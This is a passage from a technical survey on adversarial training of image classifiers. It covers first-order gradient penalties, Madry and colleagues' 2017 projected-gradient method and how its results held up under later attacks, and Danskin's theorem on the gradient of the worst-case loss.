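With this approximation, a developer can either add the penalty $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_*$ to the loss or find the perturbation that maximizes the tangent and train on the perturbed input. To first order in $\varepsilon$, both give the same update of $\theta$. All three groups trained on perturbed inputs, which needs two forward and two backward passes per example. The penalty instead requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the parameters. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data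 Gradient Regularization* (2016) presented most of the earlier proposals, including training on a mix of clean and adversarial examples, as cases of one objective with a gradient penalty.

As with the hinge loss on linear models, the size of the penalty depends on how well the model already fits each example. Huang and colleagues illustrated the point with the exact worst case for logistic regression. Take one input $x=1$ with label $+1$, one weight $w$ and a budget of 0.5. The adversary raises the loss by

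$$\ln(1+e^{-0.5w})-\ln(1+e^{-w}),$$

which is 0 at $w=0$, about 0.19 at $w=2$ and about 0.07 at $w=5$. The added loss fades as the weight grows because the adversary can push the input down only to 0.5, which is still on the correct side of the boundary. It also follows that this penalty is not convex in $w$, although the full training objective is.

### When the tangent underestimates the worst case

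Suppose an input has one coordinate and the loss near it is

$$L(\delta)=0.1+0.1\delta+2\delta^2.$$

The slope at $\delta=0$ is 0.1, so the approximation predicts a worst-case loss of $0.1+0.1\varepsilon$. The true maximum is at $\delta=\varepsilon$.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Predicted worst loss | True worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.1012 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.88 |

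The linear term grows in proportion to the budget and the curved term with its square. They are equal at a budget of 0.05, and beyond that the linear approximation misses most of the rise in loss. With two labels, a loss of 0.16 means a confident right answer and a loss of 0.88 means a wrong one. Training could remove the whole penalty by flattening the slope to zero, but the worst loss at a budget of 0.6 would fall only from 0.88 to 0.82.

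More generally, if the second derivative of the loss in every direction is at most $\beta$ in absolute value within an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the tangent is off by at most $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$. In the example, $\beta=4$ and the error equals this bound. A loss that is convex in $\delta$ lies on or above its tangent, so the approximation never overestimates it.

Training on the perturbed input is the safer of the two methods here. The tangent gives the correct endpoint, $\delta=0.6$, and the network then trains on its true loss there, 0.88. But both methods fail if the slope at the input points the wrong way, as it did in the networks that weakened their own one-step attack.

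Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples. At small perturbation budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM found nearly the same perturbations as projected gradient descent. At large budgets, the trained networks had no robustness to projected gradient descent.

### Weak attacks and the gray image

The 2015 experiments could not show whether the approximation was good enough, because every test used one-step attacks or random noise.

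Lyu and colleagues mainly reported accuracy on unaltered images. Training with the $\ell_2$ step cut the MNIST error of a maxout network from 0.94% to 0.78%, compared with 0.84% for FGSM training. They tested robustness by adding Gaussian noise to the images. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the error fell from 2.42% to 1.29% on MNIST but hardly changed on CIFAR-10 (16.88% against 16.80%). They also estimated that such noise would rarely produce an adversarial example, and concluded that the worry about adversarial examples was somewhat overcautious. Their estimate doesn't cover perturbations that an attacker chooses deliberately.

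Shaham and colleagues collected 1,203 altered MNIST digits that an ordinary network misclassified, then retrained the network on the min-max objective. The retrained network classified 80.0% of them correctly when trained with the $\ell_\infty$ step and 33.8% with the $\ell_1$ step. Accuracy on unaltered digits rose slightly with the $\ell_\infty$ step, from 99.09% to 99.33%. The 1,203 digits were computed to fool the original network, so they are an easier test than an attack on the retrained one. Shaham and colleagues attacked the retrained network only with FGSM.

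Huang and colleagues attacked each trained network directly. Their strongest attack linearizes the network, finds the wrong label that can be reached with the smallest change to the input, and moves the input in that direction by the full budget. It needs a separate gradient for every label, so they used it only for testing. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

| Training | No attack | Strongest one-step attack |
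|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.0% | 41.0% |
| Goodfellow and colleagues' mixed loss, with dropout | 85.6% | 73.4% |
| Min-max objective, with dropout | 86.4% | 75.0% |
| Standard, with batch normalization | 88.7% | 73.8% |
| Min-max objective, with batch normalization | 89.0% | 75.9% |

Batch normalization rescales each layer's outputs to keep training stable. It was not designed as a defense, but it raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 41.0% to 73.8%, almost level with the networks trained on the min-max objective. This is probably because the one-step attack worked badly on networks with batch normalization. If so, the figures for the min-max networks may also be too high.

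Mądry and colleagues found a clearer problem in the results of Shaham and colleagues, who reported 70% accuracy on altered images at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.7. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an adversary who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform gray. A classifier must then give every image the same label, so its true robust accuracy on MNIST, which has ten roughly equally common digits, is at most about 11%, whatever the training method.

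FGSM missed the gray image because it moves a black pixel (value 0) by the full 0.7 up or down and never stops at 0.5.

### Many steps as a penalty on the Jacobian

The first-order view did not end with one-step training. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, asked what penalty corresponds to an attack with many steps. Their answer uses the logits, the scores that a network computes for each label before converting them to probabilities. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of slopes of every logit with respect to every input coordinate, and its operator norm measures the most it can amplify a perturbation:

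$$\lVert J\rVert_{p,q}=\max_{\lVert v\rVert_p=1}\lVert Jv\rVert_q.$$

If the network is linear across the ball, a perturbation $\delta$ moves the logits by $J\delta$, and the furthest it can move them is $\varepsilon\lVert J\rVert_{p,q}$. Roth and colleagues proved that adversarial training with projected gradient descent is then equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on this norm at each training example. The theorem has four conditions:

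- The network is piecewise linear, as when its units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(z,0)$.
- The ball is small enough that no unit switches on or off anywhere inside it.
- The attack maximizes the $\ell_q$ distance between the logits of the clean and the perturbed input, with $p$ and $q$ each equal to 1, 2 or $\infty$. The usual attack maximizes cross-entropy instead.
- The step size goes to infinity, so that each step keeps only the newest gradient direction.

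Under these conditions the attack becomes the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix $J$ and its transpose to find the direction $J$ amplifies most. Suppose $J$ stretches one input direction by 3 and a perpendicular one by 2, and the search starts almost entirely in the weaker direction, at $(0.1,0.995)$. The amplification is 2.06 after one step and 2.98 after five. Roth and colleagues used this to explain why input-gradient penalties and one-step training protect poorly against iterative attacks. One step generally stops well short of the most amplified direction.

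The linear case can also be hard. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball and an $\ell_2$ distance between logits, computing the operator norm is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The exact formulas for linear models avoid this problem because those models have a single score.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained with the Jacobian penalty were as accurate under a ten-step attack as adversarially trained ones. Penalizing each layer's weight matrix separately hardly helped, because it limits the network's sensitivity everywhere, even where there is no data. The theorem's second condition rarely holds exactly, but Roth and colleagues measured that adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear for perturbations up to the size used in training, while ordinary networks departed from linearity at much smaller ones. The equivalence therefore describes a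 network better late in adversarial training than at the start.

### Gradient size and the number of inputs

The penalty also gives a reason why images with more pixels might be harder to defend. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) relates the size of the input gradient to the number of inputs $d$. If the gradient has a fixed $\ell_2$ length $G$ spread evenly over the coordinates, each coordinate has size $G/\sqrt d$ and the $\ell_1$ norm is $\sqrt d\,G$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the predicted rise in loss is $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,G$. This rise roughly doubles from the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

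This growth occurs in ReLU networks with the usual random starting weights, whose variance shrinks as a layer gets more inputs, but adding pixels doesn't always cause it. For example, if an image is enlarged by copying each pixel four times and the network averages the copies, each copy has a quarter of the original gradient. The $\ell_1$ norm therefore stays the same, and the larger image is no easier to attack. The $\sqrt d$ factor also doesn't appear for an $\ell_2$ ball of fixed radius, because the dual norm there is the $\ell_2$ length $G$ itself.

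### Penalizing the amplified directions without a search

Gradient, Jacobian and curvature penalties all need derivatives with respect to the input, which add computation to training. In August 2026, Johnson and Rim proposed finding the sensitive directions from the ordinary forward pass instead (*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*).

They start from the fact that a ReLU layer, applied to one particular vector $z$, has the same effect as removing a single direction from it. If $z=(1,-2,-2)$, the layer outputs $(1,0,0)$. Subtracting from $z$ its component along the unit vector $v=(0,-1,-1)/\sqrt2$ also gives $(1,0,0)$, although two units are switched off. Replacing every ReLU in this way and multiplying out turns a network with $K$ weight layers into the sum of a fixed linear part and an input-dependent part that responds to at most $K-1$ input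 directions. The training program computes these directions at each forward pass and penalizes the network's response along them, which removes the inner maximization.

The replacement is exact only at the input itself. Applying the same $v$ to the nearby vector $(1,-2,-1)$ gives $(1,-0.5,0.5)$, but the ReLU layer still outputs $(1,0,0)$.

On MNIST, Johnson and Rim found that removing these directions from adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%. Training with their method took 8.7 times less computation than adversarial training with 40 attack steps. It matched the robustness of 40-step training for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the input's $\ell_2$ length, and of three-step training up to 2%, but fell behind beyond that. A typical MNIST digit has an $\ell_2$ length of about 9,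 so 2% is a budget of roughly 0.2, compared with the 1.5 that Huang and colleagues allowed in 2015, also on MNIST. The method applies to ReLU networks and does not certify robustness. Johnson and Rim do not claim that the results carry over to larger images.

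## The projected-gradient formulation of 2017

In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues, a group of five at MIT, trained neural networks on the min-max objective that three groups had written down in 2015. The 2015 groups had approximated the inner maximization with a single gradient step, whereas the MIT group took many small steps and tested the trained networks with the same many-step attack. Other researchers have since beaten all the MIT group's CIFAR-10 results, but papers from late 2026 still use the group's training procedure as a baseline.

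### Naming the guarantee first

Mądry and colleagues first fixed the set $S$ of perturbations that a network should withstand, then wrote down the robust risk over that set, and then looked for a training method that makes this risk small. Most earlier defenders had instead picked an attack and trained a network to resist it.

The objective also gave them a way to sort the existing literature. An attack is an algorithm for the inner maximization, and a defense is an algorithm for the outer minimization. FGSM takes one step on the inner problem, and the iterative attacks that Kurakin and colleagues ran on ImageNet take several. Training on examples from several networks searches more thoroughly for the same maximum. For a given network and budget, all attacks try to solve the same problem, so the one that reaches the highest loss is the best for both testing and training.

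There was still no theorem guaranteeing that gradient steps find the optimum of either the inner maximization or the outer minimization, the difficulty that had stopped the 2015 groups. Mądry and colleagues tried to settle the question by experiment.

### The attack and the training loop

Their attack is projected gradient descent (PGD) from a random starting point. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$ and a step size $\alpha$, it works as follows:

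1. Start at a random point in the cube of allowed images around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip every coordinate that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection back into the cube,

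$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

Suppose $\varepsilon=0.3$, $\alpha=0.1$, and one pixel currently sits 0.25 above its original value. If the gradient there is positive, the step takes the pixel to 0.35 above, and the projection returns it to 0.3. (The 2017 paper prints the gradient at the original image $x$, which looks like a slip, because every step would then point the same way. The 2018 lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues have it at the current point.)

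The random start matters when the loss surface is distorted near the data. In the earlier one-coordinate example of a network that had weakened its own training attack, the loss peaks at 3 at $\delta=-1$ and has only a small bump near the clean image. An attack that starts at the clean image and takes small steps always climbs the bump and reaches a loss of only 0.12. A random start lands to the left of the dip at $-0.05$ with probability 0.475, and from there the attack climbs to the maximum of 3. Keeping the best result from five random starts finds this maximum about 96% of the time.

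Training runs this attack on every image in a batch, using the current parameters, and then takes an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images. The loss leaves out the clean images, which Goodfellow and colleagues had given half the weight. The group held the perturbation fixed when differentiating with respect to $\theta$, and justified this with Danskin's theorem and a corollary of their own. They used one random start per image in each batch, because an image gets a new start each time it comes up again.

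| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel scale | 0 to 1 | 0 to 255 |
| Budget $\varepsilon$ | 0.3 | 8 |
| Training attack | 40 steps of 0.01 | 7 steps of 2 |
| Farthest a pixel can travel | 0.4 | 14 |
| Width of the allowed range | 0.6 | 16 |

In both cases an attack that starts near the middle of the range can reach either end, but an attack that starts at one end can't quite reach the other. The strongest CIFAR-10 test used 20 steps of size 2, enough to cross the range more than twice.

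Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the parameter update needs one more of each. Each update therefore takes about 8 times as much computation as in ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and about 41 times as much on MNIST.

### What 100,000 restarts found

To see how hard the inner problem is, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack on five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from $10^5$ random points for each image and continuing every run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

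The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as two points drawn at random from the cube, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. For MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the expected distance between two random points is $0.3\sqrt{2\times784/3}\approx6.9$, about three quarters of the Euclidean norm of a typical digit image. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point in the cube.

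Yet for each image, the runs all ended at nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers, and this loss was much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. The loss landscape thus seemed to have many separate local maxima of almost equal height, so it hardly mattered which one an attacker reached. Mądry and colleagues compared this with the folklore that, in ordinary training, a network's loss has many local minima of similar depth.

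The study also gave evidence against the 2015 linear approximation of the loss. Some of the perturbations the study found had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image, which FGSM can never produce because it moves every coordinate in the direction of the gradient's sign.

Random restarts can miss a much higher peak if few starting points lead to it. Suppose those starting points fill a share $p$ of the cube. All $N$ runs miss the peak with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is roughly $e^{-pN}$. If $N=10^5$ runs produce no outliers, one can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about 0.00003. In 784 dimensions, however, a region with a share that small can still be wide in every coordinate. A smaller cube that is 98% as wide as the original in each coordinate contains only about a ten-millionth of its volume, so 100,000 random starts would probably miss a peak that can be reached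 only from inside the smaller cube.

### The first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the clustering that no attacker who uses only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input (a first-order adversary) will find significantly higher local maxima than PGD does. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack, and PGD is in that sense a universal adversary.

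"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared robustness to first-order attacks with security in cryptography, where a cipher counts as secure if no attacker with a reasonable amount of computing time can break it, even though an unlimited attacker could. The paper restricted the attacker's information instead of the computing time, on the grounds that nearly all optimization in machine learning uses first-order methods. According to the paper, a network trained against PGD would then withstand "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches".

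Madry and colleagues expected the guarantee to be even stronger against attackers who lack access to the network and must transfer adversarial examples from another one, because these attackers have less information about their target.

The conjecture is narrower than the min-max objective, and the group acknowledged part of the gap. The objective covers every perturbation in $S$, while the conjecture allows isolated higher maxima and claims only that gradient methods will rarely find them. The conjecture is unproven and concerns loss values, whereas evaluators usually care about accuracy. An attack that raises the loss only slightly more than PGD can still cause a borderline image to be misclassified.

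The gradients must also be informative. If a network's gradients are masked, PGD runs could all end at similar low losses while the cube contains a much higher one, so tight clustering alone can't certify that the network is robust.

### Larger networks

Kurakin and colleagues had suspected that training on iterative examples needs much larger networks. Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of size directly.

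Their reason for expecting one is that a boundary that separates the training points may not separate the cubes around them. Suppose that the points $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$ have label A and the point $(2,1)$ has label B. The line $x_1-x_2=0.5$ separates the two classes. An adversary that can change each coordinate by up to 0.4 can move the A points to $(0.4,-0.4)$ and $(4.4,3.6)$, and the B point to $(1.6,0.8)$, which lies on the segment between them. Any linear classifier that labels both moved A points correctly must also give label A to every point between them, so no linear classifier is robust here. A curved boundary can separate the classes, because the three squares of points the adversary can reach don't overlap.

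For MNIST, Madry et al. started with a very small network, with two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, and kept doubling its size. With ordinary training, larger networks resisted one-step attacks somewhat better, mostly at small perturbation budgets. PGD training required larger networks to work at all. The smallest ones ended up predicting the same digit for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. No perturbation can change a constant prediction, and it is right for about one digit in ten, so it minimizes the worst-case loss when the network is too small to do better.

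PGD training reached a lower loss on larger networks. Larger networks and networks trained against a stronger attack also resisted transferred adversarial examples better.

On CIFAR-10, Madry et al. compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide. Against the seven-step attack, the average cross-entropy on the training images was 1.11 for the narrow network and 0.022 for the wide one, so the wide network had learned to classify nearly all its training images correctly under attack. The gain on test images was much smaller. Accuracy under the 20-step attack rose from 43.7% to 45.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. Widening the network thus solved the optimization problem on the training set but left most of the test errors, an early sign of what researchers later studied as robust overfitting.

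### One step against many

The CIFAR-10 results show most clearly why the choice of inner attack matters. The table gives test accuracy at a budget of 8. The "random move" column uses the attack of Tramèr and colleagues.

| Network | Training | No attack | FGSM | Random move, then FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
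| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The wide network trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but none of the PGD images, so it did worse against PGD than the network with no defense. A researcher who tested only with FGSM would have preferred it to the PGD-trained network, because it was 39 points more accurate on those images. It was also more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, an effect called label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had found.

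The random move had revealed a weakness in the one-step ImageNet network but not in this one (95.0%), whose weakness appeared only when the attack took several steps.

An attacker didn't need the network's parameters. Mądry and colleagues trained a second wide network on FGSM examples, starting from a different random initialization, and tested the first network on seven-step PGD examples computed on the second. Accuracy was again 0.0%. When they repeated this with two PGD-trained wide networks, the attacked network's accuracy was 64.2%, its lowest under any of the transferred PGD attacks they tried.

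On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, the PGD-trained network held up much better:

| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| Strongest transferred attack | 95.4% |

Using more steps and more starts lowered the network's accuracy by 3.9 points, even though losses were similar from every start in the restart study. These results are compatible because an image counts as fooled if any one of the 20 runs succeeds, so a small spread in loss is enough to change the count for images near the threshold.

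Because the MNIST network was small, Mądry and colleagues could inspect its filters. Only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer were active, and each had a single nonzero weight. These filters had become thresholds of the form $\max(\alpha x-\beta,0)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. With $\alpha=1$, the filter outputs zero for any pixel with a value below $\beta-\varepsilon$, however an adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ changes that pixel. The thresholds may explain why robustness on MNIST fell sharply once the test budget went slightly above 0.3, while on CIFAR-10 it declined smoothly.

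The network had learned the thresholds during training. The group tried to copy them by hand into a new network, but PGD fooled it on every test image. By contrast, Tramèr and colleagues found that a network with pixels rounded to 0 or 1 was about as robust as the adversarially trained one, so evidently some hand-made thresholds work on MNIST and others don't.

### How the results held up

The strongest evidence for the method came from attempts to break it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, where the work of Mądry and colleagues also appeared. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that attacks could not get a useful gradient from them, for instance because the defense passed the image through an operation that has no derivative. Athalye and colleagues replaced such operations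 with smooth approximations when computing the gradient and averaged over any randomness. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 and found that only two did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Both were forms of adversarial training. Under attack, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and the other kept 15% at half that budget.

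Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defenses, shows how much adversarial training depends on the strength of the inner attack. It replaces each pixel with a string of zeros and ones, much as a thermometer's column fills to the temperature. Its designers trained adversarially on the encoded images, using a version of PGD adapted to the encoding, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut that to 30%, well below the accuracy of plain PGD training. The adapted PGD was a weak attack, and the network had learned to resist it rather than stronger ones.

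Two years later, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested 49 networks with one fixed procedure, AutoAttack. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- Two versions of Auto-PGD, which begins with a large step, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
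- An attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients.

Accuracy was more than 10 points lower than first reported in 13 of the 49 cases, and more than 30 points lower in 8 of those. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, less than two points below the 45.8% reported in 2017. Their MNIST network scored 88.50%, compared with 89.3%.

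The same experiments bear on the first-order conjecture. On the robust networks of Mądry and colleagues, Auto-PGD reached a higher cross-entropy than PGD with momentum at any of seven fixed step sizes, even with 1,000 steps. Plain PGD is therefore not the best first-order attack, but the gap was small. Across 43 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, accuracy averaged 54.84% under the best fixed-step version and 54.00% under Auto-PGD, both using cross-entropy.

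Changing the loss made a larger difference. When Auto-PGD maximized a loss based on the rescaled gap between the logits of the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label, the average fell to 48.53%. Cross-entropy has a numerical weakness that a defense can trigger by accident. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one leads by 2 in the logits, giving it probability 0.88. Multiplying all logits by 100 changes none of the network's predictions, but the other label's probability becomes $e^{-200}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

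The conjecture's weakest point turned out to be the assumption that attackers without gradients are at a disadvantage. On the MNIST network, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did modestly better than the gradient-based Auto-PGD. It reduced accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for both versions of Auto-PGD.

The gap was wider for $\ell_2$ perturbations. PGD had rarely found $\ell_2$ adversarial examples for the same network, even at a radius of 4.5, and the group first took this as evidence of real robustness. An attack that uses only the network's decisions later showed that the network was much less robust. PGD had probably failed because the network's learned thresholds mask the gradient it relies on.

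### Why practice changed now and not in 2015

The 2015 papers by Huang, Shaham and their colleagues already contained the min-max objective. Mądry and colleagues named three ways their own work differed: they explored the loss surface instead of assuming that the inner problem was too hard, they trained against multi-step attacks instead of single-step ones, and they tested their networks against other attacks besides FGSM.

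The last difference probably mattered most. In 2015, readers could not tell whether min-max training worked better than the mixed loss of Goodfellow and colleagues, because the two scored within two points of each other on one-step tests. The 2017 table showed a much larger gap, 0.0% against 45.8%. The group also released its code and trained networks and invited others to attack them. Athalye and colleagues found complete source code for only four of the defenses they studied, including this one.

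By 2018, Mądry and colleagues strongly discouraged FGSM for both attack and defense in their lecture notes. Two years later, Croce and Hein found that the most robust networks all used variants of PGD training, some with extra data.

Later networks have surpassed the 2017 accuracy figures. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, had 73.71% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The network trained with the 2017 method ranked 79th with 44.04%. The leading network was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

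Part of the progress came from better ways of running the same method. *ExGrad* (2026) proposes a modified objective and uses plain PGD training with ten attack steps as a baseline. On a wide residual network like the one that produced the 44.04% result, this baseline reached 51.84% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.74% on unaltered images.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered images has been harder to remove. In the 2017 table, PGD training lowered the wide network's accuracy on these images from 95.2% to 87.3%, a loss of 7.9 points. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate.

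One-step training, which scored 0.0% against PGD in 2017, has largely caught up with many-step training. Pan reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a small residual network trained with one attack step, once the procedure guards against sudden collapse. Only a many-step PGD method scored higher in that comparison, and it took several times as much computation. The many-step attack is therefore not strictly necessary for training, but researchers still need it to check whether one-step training has worked.

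## Danskin's theorem and the gradient of the worst-case loss, 1966 to 2023

Once the attack has found a bad perturbation, adversarial training takes a gradient step on the perturbed image, as if it were an ordinary training example. It isn't obvious that this is sound, because the worst perturbation depends on the parameters $\theta$. When the step changes $\theta$, the attacker may switch to a different perturbation, and the loss there may have gone up. Mądry and colleagues justified the step with a theorem that John Danskin published in 1966 and a corollary of their own. The theorem supports the step when one perturbation is strictly worse than all the others. The corollary incorrectly extends this result to ties between perturbations.

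### Missiles and cities

Danskin (1967), in *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems*, studied decisions that an opponent will see and then counter in the best possible way. Danskin first met such a problem at the RAND Corporation in about 1951. One side divides its anti-missile defenses among several cities, and the other side sees this division before dividing its missiles among the same cities. If $F(x,y)$ is the value left after an attack $y$ on defenses $x$, the defender wants the $x$ that maximizes $\min_yF(x,y)$.

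These are Cold War problems, and the order of moves was realistic because weapons systems such as Minuteman and Polaris were too big to hide. Danskin stressed that such problems "are not games in the usual sense" and that solving them needed a new kind of derivative. As the defender moves batteries from one city to another, the attacker's best target can switch suddenly. At that point the remaining value has a kink, so it has no ordinary derivative there.

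### The theorem

Take one training example and write $g(\theta,\delta)=L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ for its loss under perturbation $\delta$. Its worst-case loss is $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}g(\theta,\delta)$, and $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of perturbations that reach this maximum. The directional derivative is the rate at which $\phi$ changes when $\theta$ starts to move in direction $h$:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\lim_{t\downarrow0}\frac{\phi(\theta+th)-\phi(\theta)}{t}.$$

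The limit uses only positive $t$, so it describes movement along $h$ and not backward along $-h$. Danskin's theorem has three conditions:

- $S$ is compact, which for a set of image perturbations means closed and bounded.
- $g$ is continuous, and for every $\delta$ it is differentiable in $\theta$.
- The gradient $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$ is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together.

Under these conditions, the directional derivative exists for every $h$ and equals

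$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta).$$

To find how fast the worst-case loss changes, one computes the rate for each of the tied worst perturbations and takes the largest. If there is only one worst perturbation $\delta^*$, the maximum has one term, so $\phi$ is differentiable at $\theta$ and

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*).$$

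In that case the gradient at the perturbed image is exactly the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem does not require the loss to be convex in $\theta$ or concave in $\delta$. Every norm ball of fixed radius is compact, but some other threat sets may not be. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), for example, the adversary picks a probability distribution over perturbations, and the method needed extra assumptions and a separate proof.

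### Why the formula holds

The proof bounds the rate of change from below and from above.

The lower bound comes from fixing any worst perturbation $\delta^*$ at $\theta$ while $\theta$ moves to $\theta+th$. The worst-case loss $\phi$ is at least $g(\theta+th,\delta^*)$ at the new point and equals $g(\theta,\delta^*)$ at the old one, so it grows at least as fast as $g(\cdot,\delta^*)$, whose rate is $h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$. This holds for every tied perturbation, so $\phi$ grows at least as fast as the largest of these rates.

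For the upper bound, let $\delta_t$ be a worst perturbation at the new point. The old worst-case loss is at least $g(\theta,\delta_t)$, so

$$\phi(\theta+th)-\phi(\theta)\le g(\theta+th,\delta_t)-g(\theta,\delta_t).$$

The right-hand side is $t$ times the slope of $g(\cdot,\delta_t)$ along $h$ at some point between $\theta$ and $\theta+th$. As $t$ shrinks to zero, the perturbations $\delta_t$ accumulate around some point of $S$ because $S$ is compact, and that point is a worst perturbation at $\theta$ because $g$ is continuous. Since the gradient is also continuous, the slope approaches the value of $h^\top\nabla_\theta g$ at one of the tied perturbations, and this value is at most the largest among them.

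### When one perturbation is worst

Let the threat set be the interval from $-1$ to $1$ and the loss be $g(\theta,\delta)=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$. For $\theta=0.6$, the worst perturbation is $\delta=0.6$, which gives a loss of 0.18. With $\delta$ fixed at 0.6, the derivative of $g$ with respect to $\theta$ is 0.6. For $|\theta|\le 1$, the worst-case loss is $\phi(\theta)=\theta^2/2$, whose derivative at $\theta=0.6$ is also 0.6.

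The attacker changes the perturbation after each step, but this matters less as the steps shrink. A step with learning rate 0.1 takes $\theta$ to 0.54. The loss at the old perturbation falls by 0.0360, but the worst-case loss falls by only 0.0342 because the attacker recovers 0.0018 by moving to $\delta=0.54$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the fall at the old perturbation is ten times smaller and the attacker's recovery is a hundred times smaller.

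This loss is strongly concave in $\delta$, meaning it curves downward at no less than some fixed rate. Strong concavity guarantees a unique maximizer on a ball, so Danskin's theorem gives a true gradient of the worst-case loss. *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) uses this argument in one of its proofs. A neural network's loss is not strongly concave in $\delta$.

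Logistic regression provides a check of Danskin's theorem against the exact formula for linear models. In the earlier example with weights $w=(2,-1,0.5)$, input $(1,1,2)$ and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25, the worst perturbed input was $(0.75,1.25,1.75)$. An ordinary training step on that input moves $w$ along $(0.75,1.25,1.75)$, scaled by 0.245, the probability of the wrong label. Differentiating the worst-case margin $w^\top x-0.25\lVert w\rVert_1$ with respect to $w$ gives $x-0.25\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which is the same vector.

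If the third weight were zero, the attacker could move the third coordinate anywhere in its range without changing the loss, so all those perturbations would tie. The direct formula would fail as well, because $|w_3|$ has a kink at zero. Training can reach such points because $\ell_\infty$ training tends to set weights of linear models to exactly zero. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) warns more generally that the worst-case loss need not be differentiable even when the loss itself is.

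### The corollary and its mistake

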